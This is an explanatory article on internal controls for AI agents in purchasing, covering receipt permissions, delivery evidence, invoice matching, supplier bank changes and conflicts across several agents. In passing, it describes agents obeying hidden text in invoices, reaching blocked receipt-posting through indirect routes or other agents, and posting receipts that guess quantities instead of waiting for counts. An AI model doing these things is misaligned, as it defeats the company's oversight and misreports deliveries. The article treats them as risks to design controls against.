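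The approver also lacks the time to trace every receipt. Someone with 300 receipts a day can read each summary in 30 seconds and finish in two and a half hours. Tracing all 300 back to whoever counted the goods, at five minutes each, would take 25 hours, but the approver could trace 30 chosen at random in the same two and a half hours. If 2% of deliveries are short and the agent has recorded them all as complete, reading all 300 summaries has almost no chance of finding a short delivery, while tracing 30 receipts has about a 45% chance of finding at least one.

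### A good agent against a hurried clerk

The second checker does not always have to be a person. A clerk with three trucks waiting may copy the packing slip instead of counting the goods, and a clerk who has worked with the same driver for years may owe him a favor. An agent has no favors to repay and no bonus to share, so the dice experiments have little bearing on it. But it is not independent of the people who can change its instructions. If one administrator controls both the ordering agent and the checking agent, the two share a superior, as Wortham's subordinates did.

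Suppose a supplier makes 200 short deliveries, each with a false packing slip. A hurried clerk copies the slip 40% of the time and counts the goods the rest of the time, missing 5% of shortages when counting. The clerk will miss 43% of the shortages, or 86. A separate agent, built on another model and managed by another administrator, never sees the slip. It compares the weight from a scale at the dock with what the 100 laptops ordered should weigh. If it misses 5% of the shortages, it will miss 10.

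The agent does better here because of the weighing scale, and a simple script could do the same arithmetic. A language model would be more useful for untidy cases, such as a pallet that mixes laptops with monitors. The agent would lose its advantage if the supplier made up the missing weight with something else, which a clerk who opened a single box would notice.

The company has a reason to keep the clerk as well as the agent. If the two fail independently and the company pays only when both approve, together they miss about 2% of the shortages, or roughly four of the 200. Even a clerk who skips two in five counts would catch more than half of the shortages the agent misses, as long as neither sees the other's number first.

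## Independent proof of delivery and other controls for AI purchasing

The most direct remedy is to deny the ordering agent permission to create, change or reverse goods receipts. It can still order 100 laptops and ask the supplier why they are late, but the ERP system will reject any receipt it tries to post. Instructing the agent not to post receipts is much weaker, since it may misread the instruction or follow hidden text in an invoice instead.

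### Permissions for each login

A company could divide the permissions like this:

| Login | Can do | Can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering agent | Send orders within a limit, write to suppliers | Post or change receipts, switch off the receipt requirement, edit supplier records |
| Dock worker or scanner | Post receipts | Change orders, see the ordered quantity before entering a count |
| Invoice-reading agent | Enter invoices, add notes to exceptions | Change orders or receipts, remove payment blocks |
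| Supplier-records clerk | Create suppliers, change bank details | Approve invoices, release payments |
| Administrator | Grant permissions | Place orders, post receipts, release payments |

An agent without permission to post receipts may still be able to create one indirectly. For example, if the company lists the agent as the requester, Oracle's software may email it a button that records the full order as received. Before the agent starts work, someone should log in as the agent on a test system and try every such route.

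Koch and Wellbrock offer a test for deciding which rules software can enforce while an agent is acting. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, ask four questions about each rule:

1. Can software observe the event before or as it happens?
2. Is the rule clear enough to automate?
3. Can software step in early enough to help?
4. If enforcement is imperfect, can someone reconstruct what happened afterwards?

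A rule that passes the first three tests can run live, while one that passes only the fourth is left to auditors. For example, "Only the receiving login may post receipts" passes the first three. "Pay only for goods that arrived" fails the first because the ERP system can't detect what is in a carton, so the company needs a person or an instrument to check.

Koch and Wellbrock apply their test to a procurement agent and describe how its controls could fail. In one case, the agent relies on an out-of-date supplier record and sends an order to a supplier the company hasn't approved, because no check runs when the order goes out. A similar failure could happen with receipts if the software checks for one when the invoice arrives but not when the payment goes out, and someone reverses the receipt in between. In another case, a crude rule blocks a legitimate emergency purchase. Legitimate work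 might be blocked in the same way at a loading dock when the only person who can post receipts is off sick. A company should name a deputy from outside purchasing so that people don't start sharing passwords.

The paper also lists seven things to record for each important action, including the agent's identity, the rule applied, the exact action proposed and any approval. A receipt that an agent guessed from a carrier's email could still include all seven, so for receipts the company should also record who or what measured the quantity. The paper draws together 24 earlier sources and reports no new experiments, so it is useful for designing controls but doesn't show how much money they save.

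### Comparing sources of delivery evidence

Once the agent can't write the receipt, the company has to decide what evidence to base it on. The table compares six kinds of evidence of delivery for the 100 laptops. Good cost comparisons are scarce, so the last column gives rough estimates based on labor at $30 an hour, excluding equipment.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it misses | Who could falsify it | Labor cost |
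|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind count | How many boxes arrived | The wrong item in a sealed box | The person counting | $8, at 10 seconds a box |
| Barcode scan | Which labels arrived | A box whose contents don't match its label | The supplier, or the person scanning | $4, at 5 seconds a box |
| Radio-tag scan | Which tags passed the reader | A tag on an empty box | The supplier, or whoever attaches the tags | Under $1 |
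| Weighing | The total weight | A substitute of similar weight | The supplier, or whoever sets the expected weight | $1 |
| Carrier's proof of delivery | That cartons reached an address | What was in them | The driver, or someone imitating the carrier | None |
| Requester's confirmation | That someone accepts the goods | Shortages the requester doesn't notice | The requester | $1 |

The main weakness of counting sealed boxes is that it doesn't check their contents. If 100 boxes arrive but 35 contain something other than a laptop, even a careful clerk will count 100. Opening every box might take 100 minutes and cost $50, but opening five at random would expose the fraud about 89% of the time. If only one box has the wrong contents, opening five has a 5% chance of finding it.

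If a worker scans one barcode on the outside of a pallet, the quantity comes from the supplier, as it would from a packing slip. Scanning each laptop's serial number is better because the software can reject repeats, so a worker can't record 100 laptops by scanning one box 100 times. Radio tags are faster because a reader can pick up many at once without a clear view of them. But metal can block the signal, and the reader may pick up tags from the next pallet.

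Weighing a delivery is a cheap way to detect large shortages. If a boxed laptop weighs 2.5 kg, 100 should weigh 250 kg, while 65 would weigh only 162.5 kg. A single missing laptop is harder to detect, because if packaging makes the total weight vary by 1%, the variation is 2.5 kg, as much as one laptop. The company should base the expected weight on its own measurements, because a dishonest supplier could put a false weight in its shipping notice.

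The carrier's record is strong evidence of whether a truck came, but it is nearly useless for settling whether the truck brought 65 laptops or 100. An agent should look up the delivery in the carrier's own system, since anyone can write an email that resembles a carrier's. The supplier usually provides the tracking number and could give one for a different parcel, so the agent should also check the delivery address.

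The requester is often the only person who can tell whether the goods are correct and working, but a dishonest requester can confirm goods that never arrived. Jamie Petrone, who had Yale's computer hardware shipped to a reseller, would presumably have confirmed every order. Many companies register each laptop before an employee can use it, and those records are better evidence of delivery than the requester's confirmation. If the receipt lists 100 laptops and the IT department has registered only 65 a month later, someone should look for the other 35.

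A second piece of evidence adds much only if it comes from a different source. The carton label, packing slip and shipping notice all come from the supplier, so their agreement proves little. Weighing the pallet and opening five boxes would cost the company about $3.50 in labor, and a supplier could cheat undetected only if the weight matched and the five boxes held the right goods. These checks are sensible for a $100,000 order, but the requester's confirmation of receipt is enough for a $15 cable.

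The scanner or scale should send its result directly to the ERP system, not through the ordering agent.

### Fixed rules for matching and payment

Ordinary software, rather than the language model, should compare the order, receipt and invoice. Continia's *AI in accounts payable* distinguishes reading an invoice, which it calls pattern recognition, from deciding what to do with it, which requires business rules. Continia sells accounts payable software, but the distinction is sound. Language models are good at finding the quantity in a badly scanned PDF, but comparing that quantity with the order and receipt needs no judgment.

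Fixed rules give the same answer every time. A model that compared invoices correctly 99.9% of the time would still get about 10 wrong at a company processing 10,000 invoices a month, and a dishonest supplier could keep rewording its invoices until the model accepted one. The accounting firm EisnerAmper notes that COSO wants companies to treat AI outputs as claims that need validation. A language model's match would be such a claim, so something else would have to validate it.

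The match will catch most mistakes in reading an invoice, because the order and receipt come from other sources. If the agent reads a price of $1,000 as $1,100, the software will hold the invoice. The match won't catch a misread bank account number, because neither the order nor the receipt contains one. The payment software should take the account number from the supplier's record, not the invoice. It should also run the match again just before paying, in case someone has changed the order or receipt since the first check.

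*Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), by the consultancy Uniqus, includes a flowchart of a similar arrangement. The delivery is logged in the ERP system, invoices that fail the match go to a queue for people to resolve, and the process includes payment approval. An agent could collect the relevant emails for the queued invoices, as long as it can't clear those invoices itself.

### Who may change a supplier's bank details

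Combining duties is riskiest when an AI agent can both decide whom to pay and pay them. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) identifies the authority given to finance agents as the biggest risk they pose, ahead of invented facts, and gives the example of an agent that can create vendors, approve invoices and release payments.

Bacudo (2026), in *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations*, reports that the company's suite can onboard vendors, match invoices with purchase orders, execute payouts and reconcile transactions. The agents ask for human input when a decision falls outside preset limits. These limits may not stop payments to a fictitious supplier whose invoices are small and regular. A company using such a suite should find out whether the agent that adds suppliers can have a different login and administrator from the agent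 that pays them.

Changing a genuine supplier's bank details is as dangerous as inventing a supplier, as Google and Facebook found. An agent can receive the request and open a case, but a person outside purchasing and payments should confirm it by phoning the supplier. The phone number must come from the supplier's record, and the agent must not be able to edit that number either. Otherwise, a fraudster could email the agent to change the phone number and, a week later, ask for a change of bank account, and the person confirming the request would phone the fraudster.

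Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* recommends keeping the supplier list small and tidy, and confirming that a supplier is real before adding it. This matters more now that fraudsters can use AI to fake documents that used to take some skill to forge, such as a convincing registration certificate. An agent that approves new suppliers by reading their paperwork is relying on the evidence that has become easiest to fake.

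### Counting a random tenth of deliveries

If a company can't separate ordering from receiving, it can physically count some deliveries as a compensating control. If it counts a random 10% of deliveries, and 20 receipts are false, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The table shows how this chance varies.

| Share of deliveries counted | 5 false receipts | 20 false receipts | 50 false receipts |
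|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 99.5% |
| 25% | 76% | 99.7% | Almost 100% |

These figures hold only if each count is accurate and neither the agent nor the supplier can predict which deliveries will be counted. If the person counting notices a false receipt only 95% of the time, the 88% falls to about 86%. Predictable counts would do more damage, because if the ordering agent can read the counting schedule, anyone who controls the agent can cheat on days when no count is scheduled.

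Although the company has an 88% chance of catching at least one of the 20 false deliveries, it will count only two of them on average. If each costs the company $35,000, the total loss is $700,000, and the counts will directly uncover about $70,000 of it. In a long series of false receipts, the first one caught will on average be the tenth, and the company may already have paid $315,000 on the nine before it.

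A company that finds one false receipt should be able to find the others, because an auditor can search the agent's log for receipts with the same kind of source. The company may still not recover its money, particularly if the supplier has closed its bank account.

Counting a delivery works as a preventive control if the company selects the delivery as the truck arrives and holds payment until the count is done. If the company counts a week later, employees may already have taken some of the laptops to their desks. The random selection also needs to come from software that the ordering agent can't influence.

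### Conflicts spread across several agents

Agents may still be able to combine their permissions when each has a separate login and modest access. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes a technology company whose agents worked in four systems. One closed sales, another recorded the revenue, a third bought outside services to fulfill the contracts, and a fourth updated sales commissions. Every agent passed its access review. After nine months, an internal audit found 87 deals on which the company had paid more in commission than it earned after the cost of the outside services.

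Acciarri and Sullivan work for PwC, which sells advice on these risks. They don't name the company in their example, and it may be hypothetical. The example is also an odd one for segregation of duties, because no agent did two jobs that should have been separate. The company had no check on whether each deal made a profit, and one person handling the whole sale might have noticed the problem sooner.

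A company that uses AI agents for purchasing must look for conflicts of duties along the whole transaction. Suppose the ordering agent can't post receipts, but a logistics agent in the warehouse system can, and does so whenever another agent tells it that a delivery is complete. The ordering agent can then produce a receipt by sending the logistics agent a message, and a review of each agent's permissions would not find the conflict.

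To test for this, the company can:

1. List every agent and what it can change in each system.
2. Draw an arrow from one agent to another wherever the second acts on the first one's messages or files.
3. For each pair of conflicting tasks, check whether any agent can bring about both, either directly or by following the arrows.

In the example, an arrow runs from the ordering agent to the logistics agent, so ordering and receiving are in conflict. The company can remove the arrow by having the logistics agent accept quantities only from the dock scanner. The list of agents has to include those that employees built for themselves. Acciarri and Sullivan warn that the IT department may not know about these agents. They also recommend a shared identifier that follows each transaction through every system. In purchasing, the order number could be that identifier, provided every agent's log records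 it.

Uniqus similarly argues that controls should now apply to the entire workflow, including the model, its instructions and the tools it can use. Changing a prompt can therefore create a conflict even when nobody changes a permission. For example, if someone tells the logistics agent to "trust delivery updates from purchasing", its confirmation of delivery is no longer independent of purchasing.

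Better records of messages between agents will help investigate a loss but won't prevent it. KPMG's *When AI moves from assistant to actor* (2026) discusses Agent2Agent, an open standard that makes these messages easier to log and authenticate, but adds that structured communication is not a control on its own. An authenticated message that 100 laptops arrived proves which agent sent it, but not that anyone counted the laptops.

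### Guidance from COSO, auditors and NIST

The most relevant guidance for companies comes from COSO, which published its document on generative AI on February 23, 2026 (Deloitte, *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*). The document applies COSO's existing 17 principles, rather than a separate AI framework, to eight types of use, with minimum controls and suggested metrics. Deloitte calls this a capability-based view, which starts from what the AI can do, such as extracting data, processing transactions or carrying out tasks autonomously. RSM's *COSO issues guidance on GenAI, governance and decision confidence* (2026) lists two other new COSO documents, on corporate governance and on enterprise risk management.

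A single goods receipt can release $100,000, but a company might well apply only light controls to an agent's receipts because posting them looks like clerical work. In its reading of the guidance, EisnerAmper stresses that governance has to start where data enter the system, because weak controls there affect every later process. The goods receipt is one of those places in purchasing, so this reading supports stricter controls.

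COSO's new guidance is voluntary, but it can affect audits because auditors usually judge controls by COSO's framework. EisnerAmper expects auditors to refer to the guidance increasingly often. KPMG (2026) reports that finance leaders are struggling to prove that AI-assisted controls are reliable, as auditors and boards ask new questions about the evidence. The best evidence for a goods receipt is a record of who counted the goods.

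The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, has general frameworks for managing AI risk, and in February 2026 it started an initiative on standards for agents. Koch and Wellbrock, who surveyed the field that April, describe the initiative as concerned with agents' identity, authorization and protocols. These matter for keeping logins separate. But they found that the NIST and international standards mostly set out what a company should govern, without specifying where in the process to check it. For example, the standards don't specify whether a company's ordering agent may post a receipt.

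### Where people should stay in the process

Most advisers agree that people should keep some role in purchasing but disagree about what that role should be. According to ITWeb's *Keeping the human in the finance loop* (2026), Microsoft's new agents can automate accounts payable from end to end, and finance leaders have to decide how much of it to automate. The article comes from Braintree, a consultancy for that software.

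People who review only exceptions will miss false receipts, because a false receipt makes the match succeed and so never produces an exception. BCG, a consultancy, describes a finance department where people no longer process transactions and handle only the exceptions that agents flag. This would save a lot of work, since about four in five invoices are not exceptions. Sending only high-risk invoices to a person would also miss false receipts if the risk rating depends on those receipts.

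Another view is that a person should approve payments. *Addressing Control Gaps in Agentic AI Governance* (Kale, 2026) says that requiring human approval before an agent takes a high-impact action is already one of the usual controls. In *Reviewing AI in Finance Processes*, the audit firm BDO sees more risk when AI affects invoice processing or payment decisions with limited human oversight. Approval at this stage makes sense because payment is the hardest step to reverse, and an approver may notice an unfamiliar supplier or an absurd amount. But an approver who sees only three matching documents can't tell from them that 35 laptops are missing.

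KPMG expects people to move from approving each decision to supervising the system and stepping in when something falls outside its limits. This shift is probably unavoidable for a company with thousands of invoices a month. It makes the accuracy of incoming records more important, because a supervisor watches for unusual figures, and a false receipt for exactly the quantity ordered looks normal.

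The strongest case for keeping a person in the purchasing process is at the loading dock, because a dock worker can see the goods, an AI agent can't, and somebody has to unload the truck anyway. Few companies seem to see it this way, because they tend to reserve people for difficult judgments. EY describes a poll in which finance professionals sorted tasks by how much confidence leaders need in the work and how serious the consequences could be. They agreed that people should approve large journal entries that require judgment, and that agents could record standard ones. A company that divides work this way could easily hand the counting of delivered laptops to an agent, since it requires almost no judgment.

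The independent observation doesn't have to come from a person, since a scale or scanner can do much of this work. A company that can have people check only a few points should probably start with deliveries that instruments can't check and changes to bank details, then move to exceptions, and leave routine payments that have passed a sound match for last.

### Faulty agents or undefined processes

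Two writers in *Accounting Today* disagree over why AI in accounts payable fails. In *Why your AP AI will fail an audit*, Graeme Chard (2026) predicted in June that most of the agents shipping in 2026 would not survive questions about governance, though the debate so far had been mostly about what the agents can do. A month later, in *The AP audit problem starts before the AI*, Barbera (2026) argued that the software's architecture isn't necessarily the cause, because nobody can audit a process that the company hasn't defined.

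Adam Barbera founded and runs Dost, which sells finance automation (The Bond Buyer, *Adam Barbera*), so he has an interest in blaming failures on customers' processes. But Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, provides some independent support for his view. It says that early finance pilots are most likely to fail because of unclear controls, not poor technology.

Both explanations fit cases described earlier. At Epsilon, the procedures allowed the same purchasing cell to place an order and enter its receipt. An agent that followed those procedures perfectly would have the same conflict, and improving the model would not remove it. But an agent has a design fault if it fills in a missing quantity from the order when the company has told it to stop and ask for a count.

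A company can find out which problem it has by giving the agent 20 test deliveries whose messages contain no quantity. If the written procedure says to wait for a count and the agent posts receipts anyway, the agent is at fault. If no procedure covers the case, the fault lies in the missing procedure, because a new clerk would also have had to guess.
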